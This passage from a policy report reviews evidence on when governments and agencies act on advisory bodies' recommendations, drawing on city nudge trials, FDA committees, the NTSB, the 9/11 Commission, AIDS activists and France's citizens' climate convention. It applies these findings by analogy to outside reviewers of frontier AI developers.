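| Size of effect: bottom third or top third | 17% | 38% |
| City: smaller or larger | 22% | 32% |
| Staff who ran the trial: gone or still there | 19% | 33% |
| Letter or email: new for the trial or already in use | 12% | 67% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. Cities usually kept new wording they had tested in a letter they already sent, but usually stopped sending letters they had created for the trial. They dropped even two new messages that had raised the desired response by more than 20 percentage points. The researchers asked 118 people, mostly academics and staff of similar units, to predict the results. On average, they expected a gap of 11 points between new and existing communications, but the actual gap was 55 points.

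DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organisational inertia. Staff routinely send an existing letter, so changing a paragraph is easy, whereas someone has to decide every year to send a new one. Printing costs don't explain the gap, which was about as large for emails and other online messages. Differences in how well cities are run don't explain it either, because it persists between trials within the same city. The researchers didn't randomise which trials used an existing letter, though, so some unmeasured difference could still contribute.

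Evidence seems to have mattered more when the routine already existed. Among the 21 trials of existing communications, cities adopted 90% of the changes with statistically significant benefits and 45% of the others. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that officials respond to evidence when acting on it requires little extra work.

The researchers also asked city employees what would help them to adopt successful changes. Priority from senior decision-makers came top, while stronger evidence and reminders came last. These are opinions about hypothetical help, and employees may prefer to blame their bosses. Still, the answers suggest a cause of inaction that has little to do with disagreement. If the trial effects had lasted, adopting every beneficial change would have improved the outcomes the cities were targeting by an average of 2.7 percentage points, but the cities got about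 a third of that.

Counting adopted letters misses some of the trials' influence. For 22% of the trials, the city later used a similar idea elsewhere or ran trials of its own. This wider influence was more closely related to the size of the trial's effect than to whether the letter existed before the trial. It resembles the conceptual use of research that Carol Weiss described, although the evidence for it comes from what city staff happened to mention.

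### Mayors who heard about research

Evidence had more effect in Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested, with a national association of municipalities, whether telling mayors about research would change what their governments did. The researchers randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 municipalities whose mayors were attending a convention in 2016, and invited those mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local presenter described studies in which such letters had increased payment, showed a template and gave each mayor a short written summary.

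Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended. The researchers surveyed municipal officials 15 to 24 months later and found that attending had raised the chance that a municipality used taxpayer reminder letters by 10 percentage points. In the comparison group, 32% of municipalities used them. Because most invited mayors didn't attend, the average effect of an invitation was only roughly 4 points, which is still large for one short talk with no penalty attached. Mayors who could not stand for re-election were about as likely to adopt the letters as those who could, so the effect doesn't seem to have depended on electoral pressure.

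A separate experiment tested how research changes the beliefs of municipal officials, using 764 of them, mostly mayors. On average, they were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to learn the results of a study of programmes for young children. About three-quarters of them changed their estimates after seeing the results, and they gave more weight to larger studies. The researchers found no tendency, on average, for officials to favour results that confirmed what they already thought.

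The reminder letters were an easy policy to recommend because they were cheap, uncontroversial and expected to bring in money. Hjort and colleagues also concede that the session may have worked by telling mayors that such letters existed, or by drawing attention to unpaid taxes. They add that a recommendation with no research behind it might have worked just as well. That last possibility matters for advisers because the experiment can't separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of respected people suggesting something.

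### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Research influenced Brazilian mayors' decisions, but stronger results had little effect on the decisions of American cities. This is partly because the studies made different comparisons. Hjort and colleagues compared mayors who had been offered the research with mayors who had not. All of the American cities had results from their own trials, so DellaVigna and colleagues could only compare cities with stronger and weaker results. Having any result at all might have influenced every city, and their study would not have detected that effect.

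The studies also defined adoption differently. A Brazilian municipality counted as an adopter if it sent taxpayers any reminder, including a text message, but an American city had to use a version of the message it had tested. The people who received the evidence had different powers too. Brazilian mayors can order a letter themselves, while the American trials often ran through department staff who needed a superior to make the work a priority.

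There is some evidence that existing routines mattered in Brazil too. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data, looking at whether municipalities used the recommended wording as well as whether they sent a letter. They estimated that, among municipalities that already sent a letter but did not use all of the recommended wording, the session persuaded 42% to adopt it. The rate for other changes, such as starting to send a letter, was 3%. The 42% estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of 21 points, and a different model fits the data about as well. They call their interpretation reasonable rather than proven, which seems right.

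Together, the two studies refute the claim that advice without leverage has no effect. They do much less to support the claim that good evidence and trust are enough, since the American cities had both and let most of their successful changes lapse. A duty to respond might do more than a penalty to overcome this inertia, because it would require someone senior to decide what happens to each recommendation.

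### Publicity

Matthew Johnson studied publicity as a form of leverage in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020). In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace-safety regulator, began issuing press releases about employers that had broken its rules, generally when the penalty exceeded a set amount. Chance largely determined whether a case fell just above or just below that cutoff, so Johnson treated it as a natural experiment and compared what happened at other workplaces after cases on either side.

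Those other workplaces complied better after a press release and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that the regulator would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Publicity can evidently provide leverage with very little effort, at least when it comes from a regulator people believe.

His evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid having workers bargain harder or leave after learning that their workplace was dangerous. If so, the publicity worked because workers could act on it.

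The estimate of 210 comes from cases near the cutoff, and it is weak evidence of what a press release would achieve with no fine behind it. Each release studied announced an official finding and a large penalty, so other employers learned that the regulator was willing to punish violators as well as embarrass them. A regulator that issued 210 times as many releases would not necessarily get 210 times the effect, because local newspapers would probably lose interest.

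### When a government ignores its panel

A panel can also gain leverage if the public resents seeing its advice refused. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere tested this in an online experiment with about 3,100 people in Belgium, reported in *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (2023). A minipublic is a group of ordinary citizens, usually chosen by lot, who study an issue and recommend what to do. Participants read about different ways of reaching a political decision. In some versions elected politicians decided without a panel, and in others the government adopted or rejected a panel's recommendations.

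Political support tended to be higher with a panel than without one if the government fully adopted the panel's recommendations, and lower if it did not. A government that asks for advice and rejects it may therefore end up worse off than one that never asked, so appointing a panel gives the panel some leverage over the government.

This effect could discourage governments from appointing panels, or encourage them to steer the advice beforehand, as Norwegian politicians did through their commissions' terms of reference. The experiment also measured reactions to a written description of a refusal, and people may react differently to a real one, such as the French experienced after their citizens' climate convention. It does not show that any government changed a decision because it feared this reaction. The result may not extend to expert panels, since people presumably object to ignoring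 a citizens' panel partly because its members are like them.

### What carries over to reviewers of frontier AI

None of these experiments involved reviewers of frontier AI, so they apply to those reviewers only by analogy. The analogy is closest for the Gujarat audit experiment, because AI developers also choose many of their outside evaluators and pay some of them. Central funding, assignment of evaluators by someone other than the developer, and unannounced repeat tests would address the same conflict of interest.

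Repeat tests might be easier for AI in one respect, because a developer can give two evaluators the same version of a model. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so two honest readings can differ. But the colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same places by the same methods, and the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant. AI evaluators often disagree about what to measure. One team may miss a dangerous ability because it looked for only two days, while another finds it after two weeks. Paying evaluators according to how closely they agree could punish the team that looked harder.

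Random assignment would also need enough evaluators who could test any developer's systems. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms that used standard procedures. An evaluator who has spent months learning one developer's systems is harder to replace. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial auditors and suggest that longer assignments may suit work that takes a lot of effort to start.

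The plants' response carries over to frontier AI less easily than the auditors', because the plants cut pollution in a state where the regulator could turn off their electricity and sometimes did. An evaluator that reports to a body without power over releases may become more accurate without changing what developers release. The inspection experiment suggests that doubling the number of tests would not change releases if serious findings still had no consequences. It also suggests that evaluators should be free to concentrate on the systems and abilities that worry them most.

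Judging by the American cities, an evaluator who wants a developer to act may do better by proposing a change to a test the developer already runs before each release than by proposing a new procedure that needs its own staff and budget. Such recommendations are likely to be modest, though. Money also matters more for AI developers, who could lose business to a rival by acting on a recommendation, a risk the cities didn't face when they reworded parking notices.

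A press release about an AI developer would reach its rivals immediately, and skilled staff can leave for another company, so workers' reactions could plausibly put pressure on the developer. But the employers in Johnson's study were reading about official findings and fines, and a poor grade from a private organisation involves neither.

An experiment on developers themselves would be hard to run because there are so few of them. Suppose researchers randomly assigned three of six developers to a new system of review, and all three then followed more advice than any of the other three. Even if the system had no effect, this result would occur by chance one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three developers from six. A less clear-cut result would be weaker evidence. Developers also watch and copy one another, so the three outside the new system might change too. Each developer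 makes only a few major release decisions a year, whereas the Gujarat study had more than 13,000 audit readings. The benefits of review would also be harder to measure than a plant's discharge, because researchers cannot observe a disaster that a delayed release prevented.

Randomising evaluations or recommendations would be more feasible than randomising developers. A funder could have a second organisation repeat a random fifth of all outside evaluations, and tell only some of the original evaluators that this might happen. Developers could agree to respond in writing within 30 days to a random half of the recommendations they receive, and researchers could check a year later which recommendations from both halves had been carried out. The second trial would directly test the effect of a duty to respond, provided that developers didn't move staff from the other recommendations to the ones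 that required an answer.

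## How often public bodies' recommendations are accepted and carried out

Governments have taken advice from expert panels for decades, and some of those panels have records of what happened to their recommendations. Several of the published rates are between 70% and 90%, but they are based on different definitions of success and were measured after different lengths of time.

### Drug advisers without a veto

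The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve a drug. The committees meet in public and usually vote, but the agency doesn't have to follow the vote. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) used the minutes of 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021 to compare the votes with the FDA's later actions. The agency acted in line with 262 of the 298 votes that could be assessed, or 88%.

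How often the FDA followed its advisers' votes on new drugs depends on when one checks. A year after the vote, it had approved 85% of the drugs they favoured and 12% of those they opposed. By November 2022, it had approved 97% and 33%. Among approved drugs, the median wait for approval was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one.

In many of the late approvals, the FDA may not have overruled its advisers, because companies had time to produce new evidence. In six cases the FDA asked the committee again and approved the drug after the vote changed from no to yes, but it usually didn't ask again. It also approved two drugs, selinexor and olaparib, before it had the trial results its advisers had voted to wait for.

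Tracking decisions for longer can also make an agency look less strict. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, summarised an earlier study that found 62 decisions in which the FDA had refused something its advisers supported. Forty-eight concerned new products, and the FDA later approved 29 of those products.

The 88% should also be compared with the agreement expected by chance. In the November 2022 count, 147 of 207 votes on new drugs were favourable, and the FDA approved 162 of the drugs. If its decisions had been unrelated to the votes, the two would still have matched about 62% of the time, because both were usually favourable. The actual rate is far higher, but the committee and the agency look at the same trial results, and strong results would lead both to the same answer without either influencing the other. Daval and colleagues say that the FDA may find its advisers convincing,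 that the advisers may be good at predicting what it would do anyway, or that it may organise the committee to favour the decision it wants.

*Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* has some evidence on the last possibility. Half of the participants in 88 meetings were temporary members, whom the FDA could in principle choose for their views. Their recommendations matched the agency's later action in 87.5% of meetings, compared with 80.7% for permanent members, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

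The FDA has more control over whether it asks for advice. It held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 but only 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites the investment bank Jefferies, which counted seven meetings in 2025 and three decisions that went against the advisers. Jefferies found a disagreement rate of 16% from 2020 to 2024. If that rate still applied, three or more disagreements in seven meetings would happen by chance about 9% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the FDA has become less willing to follow its advisers.

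The decline in meetings is easier to see. In September 2025 the head of the FDA's drug centre, George Tidmarsh, said of meetings on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed". He later appeared to retreat from the remark and then left the agency. McKenzie's *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* described a later meeting on two cancer drugs as the first drug-related one in nine months.

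Public votes give advisers some leverage, because ignoring a vote can embarrass an agency. The FDA drew heavy criticism when it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after its committee had voted almost unanimously against it. An agency that wants to avoid such criticism can hold fewer votes, as the Belgian experiment on citizens' panels would suggest. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a literature review, attributes the FDA's reluctance to reconvene committees to concern for its reputation. Daval and colleagues' data show that the FDA seldom reconvened committees, but not why. The researchers point out that meetings also take a lot of time and effort.

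### Transport safety

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American plane crashes, train derailments and other accidents and recommends ways to prevent them, but it cannot order anyone to follow its advice. According to its *FY2025 Performance and Accountability Report*, the NTSB has issued more than 15,682 recommendations since 1967 and closed 82% of them in an "acceptable" status. At the end of September 2025, 1,143 were still open.

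The board itself decides what is acceptable, and some of its requests are modest. After a ship's anchor struck an underwater oil pipeline off California in 2021, the board asked the federal pipeline regulator to publish a bulletin encouraging operators to adopt a safety management system. The regulator published one in March 2025, and the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists the recommendation as adopted, although pipeline operators were free to ignore the bulletin.

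Counting only closed recommendations can also be misleading. In 2025 the NTSB closed five recommendations to the highway safety regulator as acceptable and none as unacceptable, but another 62 were still open because the board considered the regulator's response unacceptable. Across the Department of Transportation's agencies and the Coast Guard, 197 recommendations were open for that reason at the end of the year. These had built up over many years, so they aren't directly comparable with one year's closures, but they include requests that the agencies have been resisting.

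Journalists who examined individual regulators found worse results. InvestigateTV and the Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* examined the NTSB's recommendations to the aviation regulator since 2000. The NTSB had closed nearly a quarter of them because the regulator's response was unacceptable, or replaced them with new ones after another crash. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations (2026)* cites a journalism centre's finding that the railroad regulator had acted on only five of 81 recommendations. That result must depend heavily on which recommendations the centre counted, since the NTSB closed five to the same regulator as acceptable in 2025 alone.

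Official rates can also understate the board's influence, because some companies act before it recommends anything. After a light rail vehicle ran past its stopping point at a Pennsylvania station in May 2025, the operator worked with investigators and cut the speed limit for trains approaching the end of a line from 15 to 5 miles per hour. The NTSB calls such changes safety actions and reported 356 of them in 2025, none of which count towards the 82%.

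Some recommendations from the same accident are acted on much faster than others. In January 2025, a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued urgent recommendations that March, and by its account the transport secretary acted on them immediately. Its final report made 50 recommendations. Six months after adopting that report, the NTSB complained that the country was no closer to fixing many serious safety gaps, although it credited Congress with historic steps.

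### Auditors, inquiries and royal commissions

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for the US Congress. According to its recent annual performance reports, agencies had implemented around three-quarters of its recommendations after four years. GAO checks at four years because, in its experience, agencies seldom carry out a recommendation they have left undone for that long. GAO's own staff decide whether an agency has done enough for a recommendation to count as implemented.

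GAO has an unusually powerful audience in Congress. Agency heads must report in writing what they have done about its recommendations, both to congressional oversight committees and, when they next ask for money, to the committees that control their budgets.

A British public inquiry held under the Inquiries Act 2005 can compel witnesses to give evidence, but the act doesn't require ministers to respond to the inquiry's recommendations. There is no comparable long-run implementation rate for inquiries. The Institute for Government, a think tank, examined 68 inquiries held since 1990 in *How public inquiries can lead to change* (2017) and found that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six.

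In Australia, estimates of how many royal commission recommendations have been implemented depend heavily on who makes them. In 2018 the consultancy Deloitte Access Economics reviewed the 339 recommendations of the Royal Commission into Aboriginal Deaths in Custody, which had reported in 1991. It judged that governments had fully implemented 64% and mostly implemented another 14%. A group of academics objected that the review relied too much on governments' accounts of their own actions. The commission had urged governments to use prison only as a last resort, yet the Indigenous share of Australia's prisoners had roughly doubled since its report.

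| Body | Who counts | What counts as success | Result | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA committees, votes on new drugs, 2010–2021 | Daval and colleagues | The FDA's decision matches the vote | After one year: 85% for favourable votes, 88% for unfavourable. By November 2022: 97% and 67% | Public votes, but no duty to follow them |
| NTSB, since 1967 | NTSB | The board judges the recipient's action acceptable, however long it took | 82% | A reply deadline for the transport secretary, a public database and reports to Congress |
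| GAO, recent years | GAO | The agency acts within four years | About 75% | Written replies to Congress, including the committees that control budgets |
| UK public inquiries, 1990–2017 | Institute for Government | Full follow-up by a parliamentary committee, not implementation | 6 of 68 inquiries | No general duty to reply |
| Australian commission on Aboriginal deaths in custody, 1991 | Deloitte Access Economics | Governments have carried out the recommendation by 2018 | 64% fully, 14% mostly | No general duty to reply |

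### How a duty to respond works

Congress has required the transport secretary to answer the NTSB since 1975. The current procedure, set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, works like this:

1. The board sends a recommendation to the secretary, who has 90 days to reply in writing. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens this to 30 days for urgent recommendations.
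2. The secretary must say whether the department intends to adopt the whole recommendation, adopt part of it or refuse.
3. If the department agrees to any of it, the reply must include a timetable. If it refuses any of it, the reply must give detailed reasons.
4. The board publishes the recommendation and the reply in a free online database. It also judges the reply, and can keep the recommendation open with a public note that the response is unacceptable.
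5. For recommendations about airlines, the secretary reports to Congress every year on unfinished work and refusals, and explains any missed deadlines.

The secretary can still refuse every recommendation, as long as the refusals are on time and give reasons. But someone has to decide, and no one had to in the American cities that let successful policy trials lapse.

Congress has changed the duty several times, which suggests that it wasn't satisfied with a deadline alone. In 2002 it required pipeline officials by law to "fully comply" with the existing requirement. The next year it demanded progress reports on three subjects, including the safety of 15-passenger vans, and told the NTSB to alert two congressional committees if a report was more than 30 days late. These alerts are an example of what McCubbins and Schwartz called "fire alarm" oversight, in which legislators rely on others to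 report problems.

This law doesn't cover manufacturers, so the board can only ask them to reply within 90 days. The first tip in the NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* is "Please respond." Some manufacturers do more than reply. After a seaplane crash killed ten people near Mutiny Bay, Washington, in 2022, the board found that a small lock ring was missing from the controls. De Havilland Canada, which is responsible for the design, changed its maintenance manual to require mechanics to replace the ring whenever they repair or take apart the mechanism. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* describes this and two other changes by the company, and the board closed all three recommendations in April 2026. But aircraft makers have their own reasons to prevent crashes, including lawsuits and aviation regulators.

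The board's figures for 2025 allow a rough comparison between recipients who have this duty to respond and those who don't. Among recommendations the board closed that year, the Department of Transportation's agencies had an acceptable result in 27 of 33 cases (82%), and other recipients had one in 86 of 92 (93%). The gap is not good evidence that a duty to respond makes recipients less cooperative, because the numbers are small and the requests differ. The board often asks regulators for new rules, which may take years and provoke opposition, while it may ask a company to rewrite a page of a manual.

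The National Research Act of 1974 created a stronger duty to respond to recommendations. Congress passed it after the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The act set up a national commission to recommend protections for human research subjects. The secretary of health, education and welfare had to publish each recommendation within 60 days, invite public comment, and then decide within 180 days whether the proposed action was appropriate. The secretary had to publish reasons for rejecting a recommendation and act on any accepted one as quickly as was feasible.

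The comment period let people outside the commission object before the secretary decided. The act also stopped the department from funding most research on living fetuses until the commission had made recommendations on the subject. An equivalent rule for AI would stop a developer from releasing a system until the reviewer had reported, even if the developer could then reject the advice.

The department issued rules on research with prisoners in 1978 and with children in 1983, both based on the commission's work. It also proposed rules for research with people in institutions for the mentally disabled but never finalized them. The 180-day deadline applied to the secretary's decision and didn't guarantee a final rule. Even with a strong duty to respond, an agency can accept a recommendation without carrying it out.

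### Why some commissions achieve more than others

Jordan Tama, a political scientist, compared American national-security commissions in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011). Commissions had more influence when they responded to a crisis, when the executive branch rather than Congress appointed them, and when their remit was narrow. A crisis makes officials want to be seen acting, and a commission can give them specific actions to take. The 9/11 Commission is the best-known example.

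Tama's comparison is more informative than a single body's success rate because it includes commissions that worked under different conditions, but those conditions aren't independent of one another. If presidents give narrow remits to commissions they appoint to endorse existing plans, a narrow remit might not help another panel. Similarly, a disaster can produce reforms that officials would have adopted without a commission.

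Christensen and Hesstvedt, in *The influence of advisory commissions on policy debates*, measured influence by how often other people cited a commission's report, not by whether its recommendations were implemented. Among nearly 1,600 Norwegian commissions from 1972 to 2017, those with more academic members were cited more often.

Citations can capture some of the gradual influence that Carol Weiss described. However, people also cite reports they disagree with, and a government can discuss a report for years without acting on it. Governments may also appoint more academics to commissions on subjects that are already widely debated. This finding is a weak reason to appoint more academics to a panel if the aim is to get its recommendations implemented.

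For a smaller study, *The Role of Science Advisory Boards in U.S. Federal Health Policy* (2015), Lisa Fleisher interviewed members and staff involved with two federal advisory committees, one on AIDS and one on climate change. She concluded that adoption of recommendations depended partly on how much the president's administration, Congress and the head of the agency valued evidence. If she is right, the same advice from the same panel could be adopted under one agency head but not the next.

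Nittoli (2003), in *Acts of Commission*, reviewed more than a dozen American commissions for a foundation considering sponsoring one. She advised sponsors to make only a few recommendations, keep them within the audience's power to carry out, and pay for follow-up work after the report. She also thought commissions did best either before the public had noticed a problem or once it was prominent and people were arguing over solutions. The advice is sensible, but the study was informal, and a panel could follow part of the advice just by dropping its most demanding requests.

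### Comparing like with like

The FDA follows its advisers' recommendations 88% of the time overall, though they have little leverage beyond publicity. The rate for GAO, which has the help of Congress's budget committees, is about 75%. This difference doesn't show that leverage is useless, because GAO often asks an agency to begin work that it could otherwise avoid. The FDA has to rule on a company's application whatever its advisers say, so following them doesn't require it to start anything new.

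Like the FDA with a new drug, a developer with a new AI system has to choose between releasing it and waiting, whether or not a reviewer offers advice. Advice on that choice might therefore influence the developer more easily than advice to set up a new safety programme. But a developer that delays a release loses its own sales, whereas the FDA's delays cost the drug company sales, so the FDA's record probably overstates how readily a developer would accept the same kind of advice.

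The mix of easy and hard recommendations can also hide the effect of leverage. For example, if an agency carries out 90% of easy recommendations and 30% of hard ones, a panel that makes eight easy recommendations and two hard ones can expect an overall rate of 78%, while a panel that makes three easy and seven hard can expect 48%. If Congress then gave the second panel enough leverage to raise the rate for its hard recommendations to 50%, its overall rate would rise to 62%, still well below that of the panel with no leverage.

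In the existing counts, some recipients resisted recommendations for years despite having a duty to respond. We can't tell from these counts how many more recommendations recipients implemented because of that duty, since nobody knows what the same recipients would have done without it.

The NTSB's records could help answer that question, since the board often sends one recommendation to many recipients. After a gas explosion killed seven workers at a Pennsylvania chocolate factory in 2023, the board addressed recommendations to all 50 states, among others. If only some states required their officials to answer such recommendations publicly, researchers could compare how the states responded to the same advice. They would still have to allow for other differences, because a state that passes such a law may already take safety more seriously.

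## Case histories: excluded groups, political pressure and control of the panel

Such clean comparisons are rare, so much of the evidence on leverage comes from following single panels from appointment to the results of their advice. The best clues to what would have happened without the pressure are what the decision-maker already planned to do and how similar panels with less help fared.

### Bereaved families and the 9/11 Commission

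President George W. Bush at first opposed an independent commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001. Relatives of the dead spent a year campaigning for one, and Congress created it in late 2002. The 9/11 Commission's *Family Liaison Page* calls the families "instrumental" in the commission's creation. Twelve of the campaigners formed the Family Steering Committee to monitor the commission's work.

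None of the families had a seat on the commission, but they fought for its access to evidence. In its *Press Conference Remarks* (2003), the Family Steering Committee complained that government "minders" still sat in on interviews, although the commission's chairman and vice chairman had publicly protested. In its final statement (2005), the committee said it had also worked with the commission to get more money, more time, and access to witnesses and documents. Campaigners may overrate their own importance, but according to Fox News' *Families Not Done Pressing Gov't*, the commission's chairman, Thomas Kean, and Senator John McCain also credited the families with making reluctant officials hand over sensitive information.

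The commission published 41 recommendations in July 2004, less than four months before a presidential election, and Kean privately asked the families to keep pushing. *Present at the Beginning* (Collins and Harman, 2024) describes how the Senate committee responsible for the bill, chaired by Susan Collins, held eight hearings in six weeks and took testimony from the families. The Senate passed the bill by 96 votes to 2.

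The intelligence reform bill nearly failed in the House of Representatives. On 20 November, two Republican committee chairmen blocked a vote despite direct appeals from Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Blocks Intelligence Reform Bill* (2004). One of them, Duncan Hunter, feared that a powerful intelligence director would interfere with the military's access to intelligence. He gave way after Collins's staff suggested adding that the law would "respect and not abrogate" the defense secretary's authority. Bush signed the bill on 17 December. It created a director of national intelligence to lead the country's spy agencies, a national counterterrorism center and a civil liberties board.

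Senator Joseph Lieberman, who sponsored the bill with Collins, doubted that this would have happened without the families, according to NBC News Clone's *Mothers of 9/11 victims pushed intel bill*, a rewritten copy of a newspaper report. But he was thanking two bereaved mothers on the day of a victory, so he was not a neutral witness. Earlier panels offer better evidence. During the debate Collins displayed a poster listing half a century of studies that had called for intelligence reform, with little result. In early 2001 one panel, the Hart-Rudman Commission, warned of the danger of an attack on American soil. Tama recounts in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* that the New York Times published no article on its report, and that Bush and Cheney declined a briefing.

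Those earlier panels worked before the attacks and without pressure from the families, so a fairer comparison is with Congress's own Joint Inquiry, which also investigated 9/11. Erik Dahl notes in a review in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012) that some of the inquiry's members dissented harshly from its report and that its proposals attracted little public support. The 9/11 Commission was unanimous and ran a long publicity campaign. Those differences, not all of which were due to the families, could explain some of its greater success.

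Without the families, an independent commission probably would not have been created so soon, or would have had less time and fewer documents. Some intelligence reform was likely anyway, given the attacks, the Senate vote and the president's eventual support. But the bill came so close to failing that even modest pressure may have been decisive.

The 9/11 Commission's members continued their work with private funding after the commission closed. In December 2005 their *Final Report on 9/11 Commission Recommendations* (Kean, Hamilton and colleagues, 2005) graded progress on all 41 recommendations. They gave one A−, twelve Bs, nine Cs, twelve Ds and five Fs, and marked two incomplete. The new intelligence director and counterterrorism center each got a B. The civil liberties board got a D because, a year after it was created by law, it had no staff or office and had never met.

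Congress carried out more of the recommendations through a second act in 2007, and by 2011 nine of the 41 remained unfinished, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Tenth Anniversary Report Card*. Congress made little progress on the recommendations to reform itself. The commission had complained that 88 congressional committees and subcommittees oversaw the Department of Homeland Security. Ten years later there were 92, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *9/11 commission members warn of emerging threats in new report* (2014). The families had influenced the spy agencies through Congress, but they had no comparable way to make committee chairmen give up power.

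The families didn't all want the same thing. The steering committee had twelve self-appointed members, while the victims had thousands of relatives. A rival group, Families for Secure America, wanted the bill to include border-security measures. It complained that politicians had convinced the steering committee these measures would kill the bill (The Washington Times, 2004). Pressure also doesn't ensure that a recommendation is a good one. Jane Harman, one of the bill's negotiators in the House, thinks the country is better off with the law but isn't sure about the large permanent staff that grew around the new director. The Christian Science Monitor's *9/11 lessons not learned* quotes Paul Pillar, a former intelligence official, who thought the reform had merely put another agency on top of the existing ones.

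### Patients who learned the science

The 9/11 families mostly endorsed experts' recommendations, whereas American AIDS activists had their own, including some about the design of clinical trials. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) examines how people without scientific credentials persuaded researchers and officials to take them seriously.

The FDA approved the first AIDS drug, AZT, in early 1987. Trials of other drugs were slow, and their rules kept many patients out. Some trials gave half the participants a placebo and barred everyone from taking other medicines, including drugs that prevented deadly infections. People with AIDS had little say because they didn't sit on the committees that designed the government's trials.

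AIDS activists began by protesting in October 1988, when more than a thousand demonstrators surrounded the FDA's headquarters and police arrested well over a hundred of them. Later that month the agency issued faster procedures for drugs against life-threatening illnesses. The protest had less influence than the timing suggests, because the agency had been working on those procedures since the summer at the request of Vice President George H. W. Bush, who led a task force on cutting regulation.

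Activists also taught themselves virology, statistics and the rules of drug approval. Epstein describes how they learned the language of researchers, presented themselves as the patients' representatives, combined moral arguments with methodological ones, and took sides in disputes that scientists were already having. One dispute was over the ban on trial participants taking other medicines. Researchers wanted the ban because a trial is easier to interpret if the participants differ only in the drug under test. Activists replied that desperate people would take other medicines anyway and lie about it, which would make the data false. They added that doctors needed to know how a drug worked in ordinary patients, who take several medicines at once. Some statisticians already preferred trials of that kind, and the activists supported them.

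The activists had leverage in making this argument because a trial needs patients who will enrol and follow instructions. Some participants had their pills analysed to find out whether they were on the placebo, and some shared pills with one another. Researchers who ignored the patients' objections risked getting useless results. Beyond this threat of non-cooperation, the activists could tell researchers how to design a better trial, which made it easier to give them what they wanted.

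By the early 1990s activists had voting seats on committees of the government's AIDS trials network. Researchers admitted a wider range of patients and let them take more of their other medicines. The government also gave experimental drugs to some people who couldn't join a trial, and in 1992 the FDA adopted a rule that let it approve drugs for serious illnesses based on early signs of benefit, such as a rise in immune-cell counts. *AIDS and Objectivity*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Epstein's later book, says the conflicts that AZT helped to start fundamentally transformed the FDA.

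Drug companies and opponents of regulation also wanted faster approval, so it would probably have come without the activists, though perhaps later. The seats on research committees and the looser trial rules had no such powerful backers, so they are better evidence of what the activists achieved.

The activists who gained seats weren't right about everything. In 1993 a large British and French trial found that giving AZT early raised immune-cell counts but didn't help patients live longer, which cast doubt on the kind of evidence used for the faster approvals. The next year, some activists who had campaigned for faster approvals asked the FDA to require a larger trial of a new type of drug. The activists who mastered the science were mostly white, educated gay men. Women and drug users with AIDS often had different needs, and they had less say than the term "patient representative" implied.

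### A citizens' panel with a president's promise

France filled a climate panel entirely with ordinary people. In November 2018 a planned rise in fuel tax set off the yellow-vest protests, and the government dropped the increase. President Emmanuel Macron then announced the Citizens' Convention for Climate. Its organisers chose 150 people by lot and balanced them by sex, age, education, occupation and region. From October 2019 to June 2020, with help from experts, the members worked out how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40% below their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Macron promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or to the officials who write regulations.

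The convention made 149 proposals, and Macron accepted 146 of them within days. He refused three, including a motorway speed limit of 110 kilometres per hour. But the government and parliament often went on to do much less than the convention had proposed.

| The convention's proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| End domestic flights where a low-carbon alternative takes less than four hours | A ban where the train takes less than two and a half hours, with exceptions |
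| Tax cars that weigh more than 1,400 kg | A tax on cars that weigh more than 1,800 kg |
| Require full renovation of inefficient homes by 2040 | Gradual bans on letting the least efficient homes |
| Ban advertising for highly polluting products | A ban for fossil fuels, and from 2028 for the most polluting cars |
| Make ecocide a crime | A less serious offence with the same name |
| Pause the introduction of 5G mobile networks | No pause |

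These six examples are not a representative sample, but they show why estimates of the convention's success differ. None of the six proposals took effect as written, but five took effect in a weaker form, so the success rate is 0% if only intact proposals count and 83% if weakened ones count too. Ministers included weakened proposals when they said that most of the convention's proposals had been carried out wholly or partly. The environmental news site Reporterre counted only intact ones in early 2021 and found that the government had kept about a tenth of the convention's proposals.

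Counts also differ because some include only the climate law of August 2021, while others add budgets, decrees and promises. All of them weight minor and major proposals equally, although the convention's task was to reduce emissions by a stated amount. When its members met again in February 2021, they gave the government's handling of their proposals an average score of 3.3 out of 10.

Some of the measures would have gone ahead without the convention. In spring 2020, before the convention reported, the government rescued Air France on condition that the airline give up domestic routes where the train took less than two and a half hours. The later law extended that demand. The tax on heavy cars probably owes more to the convention, since the finance minister had opposed it before the government settled on the higher threshold.

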